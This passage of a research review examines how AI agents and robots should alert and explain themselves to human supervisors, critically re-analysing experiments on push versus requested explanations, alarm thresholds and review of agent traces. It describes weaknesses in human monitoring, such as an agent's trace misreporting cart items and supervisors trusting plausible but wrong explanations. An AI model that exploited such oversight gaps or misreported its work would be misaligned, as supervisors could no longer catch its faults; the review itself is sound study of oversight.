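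An agent is often unsure whether there is a fault. Suppose an alert about a real fault prevents 100 units of harm and each interruption causes 2. If interruptions were the only harm from false alarms, the agent should send an alert whenever the probability of a fault exceeds 2 percent. But about 98 percent of alerts sent near that threshold would be false, and people who receive many false alarms start to ignore the real ones.

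This invented example compares two alarms over 100,000 checks, 100 of which involve a fault. It assumes the supervisor acts on 60 percent of alerts from the alarm that is usually wrong and 95 percent of alerts from the other.

| | Sensitive alarm | Strict alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Faults announced | 95 | 80 |
| False alarms | 2,000 | 100 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 5% | 44% |
| Faults the supervisor acts on | 57 | 76 |

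The strict alarm misses four times as many faults as the sensitive one, yet the supervisor deals with more faults when using it. The sensitive alarm would do better only if the supervisor acted on more than 80 percent of its alerts. To choose the threshold, a designer therefore needs to know how people respond to the alarm over weeks of use, as well as how accurate the detector is.

### Four ways to interrupt

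McFarlane compared four ways to deliver an interruption. He imagined an operator who navigates a drone while eight software agents search for news that could affect its mission.

- Immediate: the operator has to stop navigating and deal with the agent at once.
- Negotiated: the agent announces that it has something to report, and the operator decides when to hear it.
- Mediated: another program decides when the agent may interrupt.
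- Scheduled: the agents report at fixed times, such as every 15 minutes.

In his experiment, 36 people played a video game in which they moved stretcher-bearers to catch diplomats jumping from a building. Matching puzzles interrupted them 80 times in each 4.5-minute round. An open puzzle hid the game, which kept running. In the negotiated version, a blank puzzle flashed for 0.15 seconds and the player chose when to open it. The mediated version held puzzles back while many diplomats were in the air, and the scheduled version delivered them every 25 seconds.

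Players did best overall with negotiated interruption, but they got to the puzzles slightly sooner with immediate interruption, which McFarlane recommends when small delays are critical.

The puzzles were unrelated to the game, so the experiment measured the harm from interruptions but not their possible benefit. A supervisor's alert, by contrast, may concern the vehicle they are watching. The mediated version also estimated workload only from the number of diplomats on the screen, and a program with a better measure might have done better.

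When a fault has a deadline, letting the operator negotiate when to deal with it is risky unless they know how long it can wait. A first notice such as "vehicle 4, obstacle ahead, 20 seconds" would let them decide. The agent would push this notice, and the operator could pull the rest of the explanation.

### Predicting surprise

An agent may also need to explain a sensible action that looks wrong, even when it has no fault or news to report. Krause and Vossen (2020), in *When to explain*, note that many studies of explanation have relied on the user to ask for one. An agent that volunteers explanations needs a trigger, meaning a condition its software can check.

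*Explanation to Avert Surprise* (Gervasio, Myers and colleagues, 2018) proposed that an agent explain itself when it anticipates that something will violate its human partner's expectations, early enough to prevent the surprise. The agent needs some record of what the person expects. For the search robot, this could be the route on the shared map. Before each move, the robot would compare the next room with the route and send a message only if they differed.

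Software could check for other conditions in the same way. The messages here are invented.

| Trigger | What the software compares | Message |
|---|---|---|
| Expected surprise | Next action and the plan the person has seen | "Skipping room 201, already searched" |
| Failed assumption | Sensor readings and what the plan requires | "The door is locked, so I can't enter room 205" |
| Approaching limit | Remaining battery and the power needed to return | "I have to turn back in two minutes" |
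| Irreversible action | Next action and a list of actions that can't be undone | "About to release the package" |

The expected-surprise trigger matches people's wishes fairly closely, since respondents in Wang and colleagues' survey wanted explanations more when a robot surprised them. Gervasio and colleagues wanted mainly to stop people from mistaking sensible behavior for a fault, but surprise also leads a supervisor to question an agent that really is wrong. If the robot has confused room 201 with room 210, its explanation is false and removes the supervisor's reason to ask.

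### Before or after the event

In *Reactive or Proactive?*, LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024) built the failed-assumption trigger into a robot that fetches a screw and puts it in a tray of gearbox parts. They added checks to the robot's program, such as whether its camera image was up to date. In the proactive version, the robot explained the problem as soon as a check failed. In the reactive version, it tried the action, failed, and then explained. A third version reported only that it couldn't complete the task.

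The researchers showed videos of the robot to 186 people. In each video, the screw bin was empty, someone moved the bin, or the tray was out of reach. This table gives the share of viewers who picked the correct cause from a list.

| Cause of failure | No explanation | Explained afterward | Explained in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin empty | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| Bin moved | 59% | 57% | 73% |
| Tray out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |

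Viewers also trusted the proactive robot most, rating it 4.47 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.08 for the reactive robot and 3.66 for the one that gave no explanation.

The early message may have improved understanding because it named the cause of the failure, rather than because it came early. The late message named only the step that had failed, such as detecting a screw. Viewers' ratings of timing also seem to reflect content. The reactive robot and the robot without an explanation spoke at the same point, yet viewers rated the reactive robot's timing as more appropriate. To isolate timing, researchers would have to give the same cause early to one group and late to another. They would also need to let people do something about the problem, which LeMasurier and colleagues' viewers could not do.

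Zhu and Williams (2020) studied explanations that a robot gave before it acted. According to Zhu's thesis, *Effects of Proactive Explanations by Autonomous Systems on Human-Robot Trust* (2020), participants played a computer game while a robot behind them collected supplies for the game. They had to turn around to see which supplies the robot was collecting. The robot worked silently, announced what it would collect next, or announced it and gave the reason.

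Among the 21 participants with usable data, trust averaged 7.1 before the game, 6.7 after a session with the silent robot, 7.5 after announcements alone and 7.8 after announcements with reasons. It was unclear from the data whether reasons added anything to announcements, and some participants found them wordy. Participants spent 4.2 percent of the time turned toward the silent robot and 2.5 percent toward the one that gave reasons, although the evidence for this difference was mixed. Several said the messages told them what they would otherwise have turned around to see. Looking away saves effort as long as the robot does what it announced, but the experiment didn't test what happens when it doesn't, and it didn't include a robot that explained itself afterward.

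In *Look Who's Talking Now*, Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019) compared explanations given before an action with explanations given after it. Thirty-two people rode in a simulated driverless car that dealt with unexpected events, such as an approaching police car. In one drive, the car explained each action seven seconds beforehand, and in another, within a second afterward. In a third, it explained what it wanted to do and asked for permission seven seconds later. In a fourth, it explained nothing.

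People gave the highest trust ratings to the car that explained itself beforehand. When the researchers averaged the ratings for explanations given before and after the car acted, trust was no higher than for the car that gave no explanation. People considered the car that asked for permission less intelligent than the one that explained and then acted, although they ranked the two about equally for trust. Anxiety and workload did not differ significantly.

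Each version came with its own set of events, so some of the differences may be due to the events. The results also can't show whether seven seconds is enough time to step in, because the car always acted reasonably and participants followed the researchers' instruction not to take control. Seven seconds is more than twice the average takeover time in Zhang and colleagues' review, but the drivers in that review were responding to an alert or a critical event. Drivers in this study would first have to judge that the car's plan was wrong.

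Du and colleagues also review a 2015 experiment by Koo and colleagues that did measure driving. Whenever the car explained its actions, it did so in advance. People felt most positive when the car explained only why it was acting, but they drove most safely when it explained both why and how, and least safely when it explained only how.

### Speaking later or not at all

An agent can also delay a message or not send it. In *When2Talk*, Hamid, Li and Liang (2026) had 41 people ride in a virtual driverless car while watching the road or using a phone. Under one policy, the car commented on every event immediately. Under the other, it spoke immediately, waited 20 seconds or stayed silent, depending on the event and what the passenger was doing.

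On seven-point scales, the selective policy cut perceived interruption from 3.71 to 2.14 and left trust unchanged. Usefulness ratings fell from 4.51 to 3.71, with significant drops only for events where the car gave no message. Delayed messages seemed about as useful as immediate ones, though one of them concerned a blocked drop-off point, where a passenger has time to spare. In the six-vehicle example, a 20-second delay would use half the intervention window.

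Some of the passengers saw no need for comments on things they could see through the windshield. Others had relied on the comments as evidence that the car had detected what they saw, and were unsure without them. A person who has to decide whether to intervene needs that evidence more than a passenger does. If a pedestrian steps into the road and no comment follows, a supervisor can't tell whether the car detected the pedestrian but omitted the comment as too obvious, or didn't detect the pedestrian at all. A small symbol on a display could confirm the detection without interrupting anyone.

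### An assistant that leaves out what people know

The studies by LeMasurier, Zhu, Du and Hamid and their colleagues mostly measured attitudes and understanding, while *Must AI Spell It Out?* (Das, Demberg and Feit, 2026) measured whether people caught problems in time. Its 114 participants monitored four simulated delivery drones on a grid of 24 numbers, such as battery level, altitude and wind speed. The numbers changed every 2.25 seconds, and participants had to click on any that became critical. The grid did not use colors or flashing to highlight them. Each scene lasted about 17 seconds and usually contained three or four problems.

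Before each scene, participants received a briefing that covered either 75 percent or 30 percent of the coming problems. During the scene, a voice assistant gave them alerts. Each participant used one of two assistants for all 20 scenes, ten with each kind of briefing.

The basic assistant named every problem in full, such as "drone 3, battery low", in the order the problems arose. Once it used up its speaking time, it could only beep. The other assistant, a planner, used a model of what the participant knew to decide which problems to mention, when, and in how much detail. For someone whose briefing had covered drone 3's battery, "battery low" might be enough. Full alerts took 2.8 seconds on average and shortened ones took 1.7, so shortening alerts left the planner time to mention other problems.

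| Share of problems caught | Basic assistant | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| All scenes | 78.5% | 85.8% |
| Well-briefed scenes | 82.4% | 85.7% |
| Poorly briefed scenes | 74.5% | 86.0% |

The overall gain was 7.3 percentage points, and about 80 percent of the extra catches came from the poorly briefed scenes. The difference in well-briefed scenes was not statistically significant. Participants with the planner were also better at telling real problems from normal readings, so they weren't just clicking on more numbers.

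People coped well with the shortened alerts. Their first click was correct 92.7 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for someone guessing from the words alone. By the end of the scene, they had found a problem that the alert referred to in 95.3 percent of cases, slightly below the 97.9 percent for full alerts. They needed about 0.6 seconds longer to find the right number after a shortened alert ended, but they still found it half a second sooner overall because the alert was shorter. One participant, however, felt that the partial answers had slowed them down.

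The planner's choice of problems probably mattered more than its brevity. It announced 94 percent of the problems missing from the briefing, while the basic assistant announced 38 percent. The basic assistant ran out of speaking time before the last problems appeared, so it announced none of those that began at the fourth or fifth step of a scene, and participants caught 47 percent of them. The planner announced 83 percent of these late problems, and participants using it caught 90 percent. Late problems made up less than a tenth of the total but accounted for about half of the planner's extra catches. An assistant that used full sentences and saved some speaking time for late problems might have achieved much of the gain.

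Das and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of problems, the timing and the amount of detail all varied together, so the experiment can't show that leaving words out caused the improvement. A third assistant that chose problems as the planner did but named each one in full could help separate these factors. The experiment also doesn't compare push with pull, because both assistants spoke without being asked.

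The planner knew exactly what each participant had read because the researchers wrote the briefings. Most real agents would lack this advantage. They would have to infer what a supervisor had noticed and remembered, and if they guessed wrong, they might leave out a detail the supervisor needed.

Participants here caught a problem by clicking on a number. This is closer to intervention than rating their trust, but they didn't have to work out a remedy. The planner also didn't improve their understanding of the scene afterward, as measured by a questionnaire on which readings had become critical. That understanding matters little if a click solves the problem, but it matters more if the supervisor has to brief a colleague or deal with the consequences.

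### Faults the agent doesn't recognize

Both assistants in Das and colleagues' study had correct information about every drone, but a real agent can announce only the faults it recognizes, however well it times its messages. In Horvitz and colleagues' terms, an alert has no value to an agent that assigns the fault zero probability. LeMasurier and colleagues chose by hand which assumptions their robot checks, and it gives no early warning of a failure that breaks none of them. If the robot put the wrong kind of screw in the tray, it might not send a late message either, because every step would appear to have succeeded.

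A separate monitor with its own sensors, like the NTSB recommended for ships' position receivers, could catch some of these faults. It would miss any that neither the agent nor the monitor could detect.

A reliable agent can also make its supervisor less likely to ask about the faults it misses. In the six-vehicle example, a vehicle that brakes for no visible reason has a 5 percent chance of a fault, and asking is worthwhile above 1.3 percent. Suppose the agent immediately announces 80 percent of such faults and has announced nothing. The chance of a fault is now

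(0.05 × 0.2) / (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95) ≈ 0.01

or about 1 percent, so a sensible operator doesn't ask. That is the right choice on average, but every fault that remains is one the agent failed to announce, and the operator has now stopped looking for it. An operator who knew that the agent couldn't detect a particular kind of fault, such as a wrong destination, would learn nothing about it from the agent's silence and would still have reason to ask.

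## Experiments comparing automatic and requested explanations

Few experiments have given some people an agent's information automatically and made others ask for it. Researchers who study human teams started with the easier approach of recording what teammates told each other, counting how much of it was unprompted, and checking whether teams that volunteered more information also performed better.

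### The anticipation ratio

Elliot Entin and Daniel Serfaty, who studied naval command teams in the 1990s, described a team's habits with a single number, the anticipation ratio:

anticipation ratio = information sent / information requested

If a team passes on 30 pieces of information and makes 10 requests, its ratio is 3. If people shared information only when asked, and each request got one answer, the ratio would be 1. A higher ratio means teammates pushed some information before anyone asked for it. Some researchers count requests among the messages sent, which adds 1 to every ratio, so figures from different papers may not be comparable.

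In Entin and Serfaty's research, teams that relied more on volunteered information made fewer errors under a heavy workload. In *Implicit Coordination Strategies for Effective Team Communication*, Butchibabu and three colleagues (2016) found a related pattern in 13 teams of four people who fetched colored blocks in a computer game. The players sat in silence behind boards, saw only the blocks in the room they were in, and sent each other ready-made messages. The tasks ranged from fetching six blue blocks to fetching six blocks of five colors in a fixed order, and in the hardest task it helped to know what the others were carrying.

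The five fastest teams had higher anticipation ratios than the five slowest on the hardest task and on one medium-difficulty task. Volunteering information may have made them faster, but the slowest teams' ratios may also have been lower because a team that loses track of its blocks has more to ask about. The fastest teams also volunteered more messages per second, partly because a team that finishes sooner fits the same number of messages into less time.

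The content of the messages may matter more than their number. On the easiest task, the slowest teams sent more status updates, such as "I am in Room A1", than the fastest teams. On the hardest task, the fastest teams sent more messages about the blocks still to come. Butchibabu and colleagues call this second difference significant, but its *p*-value of 0.039 is above the threshold of 0.017 they had set to allow for multiple comparisons.

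The ratio is also a risky target for designers of systems for supervisors. Suppose the people in the first example stop noticing half of the things they should ask about. They now make 5 requests and get 5 fewer answers, so the team passes on 25 pieces of information. Its ratio rises from 3 to 5, which suggests better anticipation even though its members know less.

### A synthetic pilot that volunteered too little

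*Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) describes an almost five-year project to put a computer program into a human team. The program piloted a simulated drone while two people planned the route and took photographs.

*The Synthetic Teammate as a Team Player in Command-and-Control Teams* (2016) describes an experiment in which teams flew five missions of up to 40 minutes each, trying to take as many good photos as possible without setting off alarms or breaking rules. It compared teams that had a synthetic pilot with all-human teams and with teams whose human pilot was experienced in pushing and pulling information.

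Demir, McNeese and Cooke found that teams with the synthetic pilot pushed less information than all-human teams, and that teams that pushed more tended to have better situation awareness and performance. The teams with the synthetic pilot also pulled less, which suggests that teammates didn't ask more questions to make up for a pilot that rarely volunteered information.

In *Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate*, Bhatti, Demir and colleagues studied two people and one AI teammate in a similar simulator. Under degraded conditions, the two people volunteered more information to each other and trusted each other more, but volunteered information and trust both fell between the people and the AI. The people may have trusted the AI less because it told them less, or told it less because they trusted it less.

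These results are only indirect evidence about supervision. A pilot, a navigator and a photographer need each other's information to do their own jobs, whereas a supervisor may need to know only when to step in. The researchers also mostly observed how much information teams pushed, rather than controlling the amount.

### Four versions of a search robot

Chiou and colleagues had sixty people, mostly students, each work with a search robot on two 20-minute missions. A trained researcher on the other side of a wall controlled the robot, steering it through a Minecraft building and replying to participants with scripted phrases. Participants watched the robot's camera picture, which the researchers had narrowed with a wooden frame, and marked victims and structural changes on paper maps.

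On each mission, four blocked areas and four unexpected openings made the robot leave its planned route. The second mission added a collapsing wall and critical victims whom the team had to find within ten minutes. The researchers randomly assigned 15 people to each version of the robot:

- Always explain: the robot volunteered its reason for leaving the route and answered further questions.
- Explain if asked: the robot gave a reason only when the participant asked for one.
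- Pull prime: the robot followed the same rule, but the participant had opened the practice conversation by asking it a question. In the other three versions, the robot spoke first.
- Never explain: the robot gave no reasons and apologized that it was unable to help.

All four versions pushed routine status reports, such as which room was next, so the experiment mainly compared ways of delivering reasons.

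Chiou and colleagues had planned to test only three versions. They added the pull prime after a pilot test in which most people with the explain-if-asked robot never asked for an explanation, so that version hardly differed from a robot that never explained itself. They hoped that people who had started the first exchange would keep asking.

The version of the robot made no significant difference to the share of victims people identified correctly (*p* = 0.728), the accuracy of their maps (*p* = 0.136), their workload (*p* = 0.424) or their trust. The researchers had expected the always-explain robot to produce the best results on victims and maps, but also the highest workload. With 15 people per version, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference, so it doesn't show that the four versions were equally good.

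In pairwise comparisons, people with the always-explain robot had more accurate maps than people in the pull-prime group (*p* = 0.020). The researchers did not correct for testing all six pairs of the four versions, which leaves a chance of about 20 percent that at least one pair will look different when none is. The simplest correction, multiplying the *p*-value by six, gives 0.12.

The priming led people in the pull-prime group to request status information, such as the robot's location, more often than any other group. However, they asked about as many "why" questions as people in the explain-if-asked group, and their extra questions brought no measurable improvement. Encouraging supervisors to ask questions may therefore not lead them to ask useful ones.

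### How far the experiment supports push

Chiou and colleagues conclude that a robot should volunteer relevant information, including explanations it expects people to need, and let people ask for more. They also conclude that performance and situation awareness were best with moderate amounts of explanation and moderate pushing by the robot. The first conclusion is sensible advice, but it goes well beyond the evidence for it, which is one uncorrected difference in map accuracy. The second comes from an exploratory analysis with several weaknesses.

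The analysis uses stepwise regression, in which software adds and removes predictors until it finds the combination that fits the data best. Predictors chosen this way usually look stronger than they would in a new experiment. The regression also appears to treat the 120 missions as if a different person had carried out each one.

For victims, the result contradicts the conclusion. The model predicts that the robot's pushing changes performance by

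−0.07*x* + 0.01*x*²

where *x* is the amount of pushing. The first term is negative and the squared term is positive, so the curve is U-shaped, with its lowest point at an intermediate amount. For map accuracy, the terms are 0.54*x* − 0.05*x*², which gives a curve with a peak and fits the conclusion. One model therefore favors a moderate amount of pushing and the other doesn't. Chiou and colleagues published a correction to the article in September 2022, which anyone who wants to use the coefficients should consult.

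The researchers also counted a reason as an explanation only if the robot gave it in answer to a "why" question. They counted volunteered reasons as pushed information. If the always-explain robot volunteered a reason for all eight route changes and the participant asked nothing, that mission would score zero explanations. A "moderate level of explanations" therefore means a moderate number of answered "why" questions, so designers can't use it to decide how often a robot should volunteer its reasons.

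The researcher who played the robot pushed significantly more information in the always-explain and pull-prime versions than in the never-explain version, which Chiou and colleagues acknowledge as a confounding factor. The extra messages in the always-explain version could be the explanations themselves, but in the pull-prime version the robot was supposed to wait for a question before explaining.

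Some of the regression results could also reflect reverse causation. Participants who pushed more information to the robot identified more victims, but they may have pushed more because they had found more victims to report.

If the difference in map accuracy is real, the amount of pushing probably didn't cause it, because teams in the always-explain and pull-prime versions pushed similar amounts. The teams differed much more in how often people asked questions. A person typing "where are you" can't mark the map at the same time, and will probably look away from the camera picture. That would fit the five steps Chiou and colleagues count in a request, although they didn't measure how long any step took.

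The always-explain robot did not lead to significantly better maps than the robot that never explained. Chiou and colleagues suggest that people often didn't need the reasons, since the video showed them the rubble that had made the robot turn. Differences in experience with Minecraft may also have hidden a benefit. On a scale from 0 to 7, people with the always-explain robot rated their experience at 3.3 on average, compared with 5.7 in the explain-if-asked group.

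The robot also never made a mistake, so participants had no reason to stop it. Their maps show how well they followed a competent robot, which is easier than recognizing a robot's mistakes.

### Choosing which part of an explanation to see

*Demand-Driven Transparency for Monitoring Intelligent Agents* (Vered, Howe and colleagues, 2020) reports the clearest result in favor of requests. Participants worked with several simulated vehicles and an agent that could explain its reasoning. One version made them step through the explanation in a fixed order, while the other let them request whichever information they needed. People who could choose trusted the system more than those who followed the fixed order, and they performed as well or better.

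The fixed order is a weak baseline for evaluating requested explanations. Suppose an explanation has five parts that each take four seconds to read, and the operator needs the fourth. In a fixed order, the operator spends 16 seconds reaching and reading it. An operator who can choose might spend six seconds, two finding the right heading and four reading. If all five parts were always on the screen, an operator who knew where to look would need about four seconds and wouldn't have to request anything.

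The experiment by Vered and colleagues is therefore good evidence against making people read material they don't need. It doesn't show that providing explanations on request works better than displaying them continuously, or than having the agent automatically show only the fourth part.

### A talking robot in the car

*Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust* (Taylor, Wang and Jeon, 2023) compared reasons given automatically with reasons given on request in a driving simulator. Thirty people each took two seven-minute drives in a car that mostly drove itself and spoke through a small humanoid robot. When the car reached its limits, for example in fog or at roadworks, the robot asked the driver to take over.

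On the first drive, a proactive robot described the event or what the driver should do, then gave the reason. On the second, an on-demand robot left out the reason, and drivers could say "more information" up to twice per event. Half of the drivers received only true information, while one in three pieces of information given to the other half was false.

Nine of the 30 drivers never asked for more explanation, although the researchers had told them how to ask and had shown them in the first drive what they could get. Only three asked about more than four events.

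Drivers rated the on-demand robot as quicker to respond and found it easier to understand how to interact with it. They also said it took more effort to use, though their other workload ratings did not differ significantly. Some drivers who disliked it said having to ask could be dangerous when they had little time to take over. Eighteen drivers preferred the proactive robot and 12 preferred the on-demand one, which isn't clearly different from an even split.

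Volunteering the reason made no significant difference to how quickly drivers took over (*p* = 0.91). Drivers took over significantly faster with the accurate robot (1.54 seconds on average) than with the inaccurate one (2.45 seconds). Taylor and colleagues measured these times from when the robot finished saying "please take over", so the times exclude any listening before that.

Both robots announced the takeover without being asked, so drivers never had to notice the problem on their own. The experiment tested whether the robot should give the reason along with the alert, and most drivers could apparently put their hands on the wheel without being told the reason.

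One result seems to count against automatic explanations. When the robot explained itself on request, drivers who received false information obeyed fewer takeover requests than drivers who received only true information. When it explained itself automatically, the two groups obeyed about equally often. Taylor and colleagues suggest that full explanations made drivers trust an unreliable robot too much.

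That might be right, but the evidence is thin. Across both drives, drivers refused only nine of 240 requests. The on-demand robot also always came second, after drivers with the inaccurate robot had heard false statements for a whole drive. They might have become more skeptical on the second drive with either kind of robot. The simulated car also avoided obstacles by itself if a driver refused, so a driver who had refused once knew it was safe.

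Taylor and colleagues fixed the order so that drivers would know what they could ask for. They acknowledge that this may have affected the results, and suggest using separate practice events in future. Half of the drivers could then start with each robot.

### Robots that report, offer and wait

The spaceship experiment by Edgar and colleagues comes closest to measuring whether people act before harm becomes permanent, because a neglected power tube fails for good. Each participant completed three seven-minute trials in virtual reality, one with each kind of robot, in varying order. They also had to mark geological finds on a map whenever a rover outside the ship reported them. The researchers recruited 28 people and analyzed data from 23.

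| | Reactive robots | Active robots | Proactive robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they volunteered | Nothing | Damage reports | Damage reports, offers and reminders |
| Tubes repaired | 21% | 25% | 36% |
| Average time to repair | 183 s | 178 s | 162 s |
| Increase in pupil size | 6.7% | 1.8% | 1.6% |

The repair times count each tube that nobody repaired as 200 seconds. People repaired significantly more tubes with the proactive robots than with the reactive ones, but not significantly more with the active robots than with the reactive ones (*p* = 0.73). Edgar and colleagues conclude that volunteering information isn't enough and robots have to take some responsibility for the shared job.

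The averages fit that conclusion. Reports alone account for 3.9 of the 14.6 percentage points that separate the reactive from the proactive robots. But the difference between active and proactive robots wasn't significant either (*p* = 0.12), except in repair time (*p* = 0.04). The researchers also seem to have compared the three sets of trials as if different people had completed them. Comparing each person with themselves would probably have been a better way to detect a small benefit from reports.

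A robot that offers to make a repair saves the person more than the effort of asking for it. If the robot only reports the damage, the person has to decide whether to repair the tube, remember which one it was, choose a robot and give the order. By then, the robot that reported the damage may be on its way to another wing. A proactive robot names the tube, asks a yes-or-no question and waits for the answer.

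The robots also differed in how long they waited. If the person hadn't switched the tube off within ten seconds, the reactive and active robots went back on patrol, while the proactive robots asked whether the person was coming and kept waiting if the answer was yes. Some of the extra repairs may have happened because the proactive robots stayed beside the tube, rather than because of anything they told people.

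People's pupils, which tend to widen with mental effort, widened much less with the active robots than with the reactive ones. The reports accounted for most of this difference, and offers and reminders added almost nothing. The effect is less certain than the paper's *p*-value of below 0.0001 suggests, because usable recordings came from only 15 people and the test seems to treat 20 samples from each trial as independent. The questionnaires showed no significant difference in workload.

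Edgar and colleagues worried that people would pay less attention to the ship if the robots took the initiative, but ratings of situation awareness were almost identical for all three kinds of robot. People rated their own awareness after the trial, though, and someone who has overlooked a failing tube doesn't know to lower the rating. Edgar and colleagues recommend that future studies ask questions during the trial, which would be a better test.

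### Why the results seem to conflict

| Study | Who starts | Content | Time pressure | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chiou and colleagues | Robot or person | Reasons for leaving the route | 20-minute missions, with a 10-minute limit for some victims | Victims, maps, workload, trust | No significant overall difference |
| Vered and colleagues | Person, in a fixed or free order | The agent's reasoning | Mission with several vehicles | Trust and performance | Free choice raised trust, with equal or better performance |
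| Taylor and colleagues | Robot or driver | Reasons for alerts | Seconds | Takeover time and ratings | Same takeover time; requests felt quicker but took more effort |
| Edgar and colleagues, active or reactive | Robot or person | Damage reports | 90 seconds per tube | Repairs and pupil size | Similar repairs; less pupil widening with reports |
| Edgar and colleagues, proactive or active | Robot in both | Reports with or without offers | 90 seconds per tube | Repairs and repair time | Faster repairs with offers |

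Much of the apparent conflict arises because the experiments compared requested explanations with different alternatives. Requests did well against a compulsory walkthrough of the agent's reasoning, but badly against robots that named the damaged tube, offered to repair it and waited. Neither result shows how requests would compare with a short, well-timed message that contains only the reason.

The experiments also differ in how much people knew when they had to decide whether to ask. The drivers had just received an alert, and the people with the search robot could see it turn away from a blocked corridor. In both cases, the missing reason made little measurable difference. On the spaceship, the reactive robots reported damage only when someone asked. People could see that a tube was broken by going to look, but only a robot could tell them how badly. Requiring people to ask should do more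 harm when it applies to the problem itself than when it applies only to the reason, though no single experiment has compared the two.

People may like an on-demand agent because it is brief and leaves them in charge. Several drivers gave these reasons, which may also explain the higher trust that Vered and colleagues found. The drivers' preference does not show whether they would have noticed a wrong destination. In Edgar and colleagues' experiment, even mental effort, as indicated by participants' pupils, could fall without a clear increase in repairs.

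Every study changed something else along with who started the exchange. The always-explain robot gave reasons even to people who wouldn't have asked, so those people received more information as well as receiving it automatically. The driving study also changed the order, and the spaceship study added offers, reminders and waiting.

Researchers could separate these factors by pairing participants. One person in each pair would ask for explanations whenever they wanted, and the other would automatically receive the same explanations at the same moments in an identical mission. Any difference between the two would come from having to ask, since the content, amount and timing would match. A third person could receive an explanation at every change of plan, which would show how much people lose by not asking.

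The missions would also need planted faults that people must stop by a deadline, including some for which the agent gives a plausible but false explanation. The researchers could then count how many faults each person stopped in time and how often that person interrupted an agent that was working properly.

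## Live traces and final summaries from AI software agents

Researchers have begun to test people on AI software agents' work that contains known faults. These tests usually take place after the agent has finished, with no deadline for preventing harm. A coding agent writes and runs programs in a developer's files. A computer-use agent operates a web browser or other software by clicking and typing. Either can take dozens of actions in response to one instruction, and the person who gave it usually has to supervise the work.

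### What appears on the screen

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes the interface of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system that operates a web browser. The interface offers most of the usual kinds of information. Before it starts, the agent proposes a plan that the user can edit. While it works, a text trace lists each action, and a second panel shows the browser live. The agent asks for approval before it does anything irreversible. When it finishes, it gives its answer and a summary of how it got there.

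| Information | Route | Can the person still intervene? |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed plan | Push (message) | Yes, before any action |
| Live trace or browser view | Push (continuous display) | Yes, to stop later actions |
| Approval prompt | Push (message) | Yes, because the agent waits |
| Question typed during the run | Pull | Yes, to stop later actions |
| Final summary | Push (message) | Only if the work is still reversible |
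| Saved log and screenshots | Pull | During the run, yes; afterward, only if the work is still reversible |

The live trace provides push access only while it is on the screen. Magentic-UI can run several tasks in separate tabs, and a user has to switch tabs to see what another agent is doing. Users can also collapse a group of actions into a short summary, and they have to click an icon to jump to the screenshot for an action. These features shorten a long trace, but they turn some of it into pull access while the agent is still working.

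### How developers keep an eye on agents

The developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) rarely monitored agents in real time, and most never made a point of looking at an agent's reasoning. The researchers interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers divided their work into small tasks that agents finished quickly, then checked the results. Some suspected trouble only when a run took unusually long. One developer found that correcting an agent partway through didn't get it back on track, so the developer had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

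Checking the results took a lot of effort too, and the developers relied on shortcuts. They treated the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent had done, and passing tests as proof that the code was right. One said he read the plan and the result, but "I don't care what it does in between". The developers skimmed the agent's explanations, and they tended to trust the agent when working with unfamiliar technology.

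Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 developers use coding agents on their own projects and then had them draw diagrams of how they supervised the work. The developers distinguished monitoring an agent from waiting for it. Sheridan's cycle of supervisory control has no waiting stage. While they waited, some developers gave instructions to another agent and others did unrelated things, such as watching YouTube. Developers sometimes switched between monitoring and waiting within a single run.

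Interviews and diagrams can't show how many faults people miss when they work this way. Several studies have since tested how well the trace, tests, plan and summary reveal an agent's mistakes.

### Mistakes in a long trace

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues carried out three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants ran three Magentic-UI tasks at the same time. Excluding runs with technical problems or too little time, participants and the agent together got the wrong result in one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe searches, and ten of twelve calculations of a family's savings from annual aquarium passes.

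In the bad pizza order, the trace listed three items as added to the cart. The user believed it, but the browser showed only two. In the aquarium task, the agent failed to find the youth price six times and estimated it instead. Three of the six users noticed, but none of those three ended up with the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the price. Only two participants noticed. The agent had alerted one of them, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

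Participants found the trace long and repetitive, and some said it was hard to pick up again after they looked away. In the second study, the researchers therefore tried three shorter formats: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a paragraph with links to evidence, and a checklist of the task's requirements with a list of the agent's assumptions. Participants saw finished tasks and judged whether the answers were correct. They recognized 39 percent of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52 percent with the paragraph and 65 percent with the checklist. Each format had different tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

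People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this judgment, even though a search can go through all the right steps and still copy the wrong number from a page. The checklist took longer, about 525 seconds per task compared with 390 for each of the others, and some participants had trouble connecting it to what the agent had done.

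For the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the full trace and compared this interface with a copy of the original. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with each interface, and half the answers were wrong.

| | Original interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% |
| Time to recognize a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

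The small gain in accuracy amounts to two judgments out of 48. The published averages imply that participants recognized 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, and that the two extra correct judgments came from accepting right answers. So the new interface helped people find errors faster but did not help them find more, and it made them more confident in the wrong answers they accepted.

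The confidence result is based on only 11 wrongly accepted answers per interface, and its confidence interval barely excludes zero. Still, a plausible explanation is that people mistook the checklist's green check marks for an independent inspection. The checklist showed one beside each requirement that the agent had met according to its own trace, even if the trace was wrong.

In the second and third studies, every task had ended before anyone looked at it, so the studies measured review rather than intervention. The agent in the third study ran on GPT-5. Newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes, but people who rarely find mistakes also have less reason to keep looking for them.

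### When the tests pass

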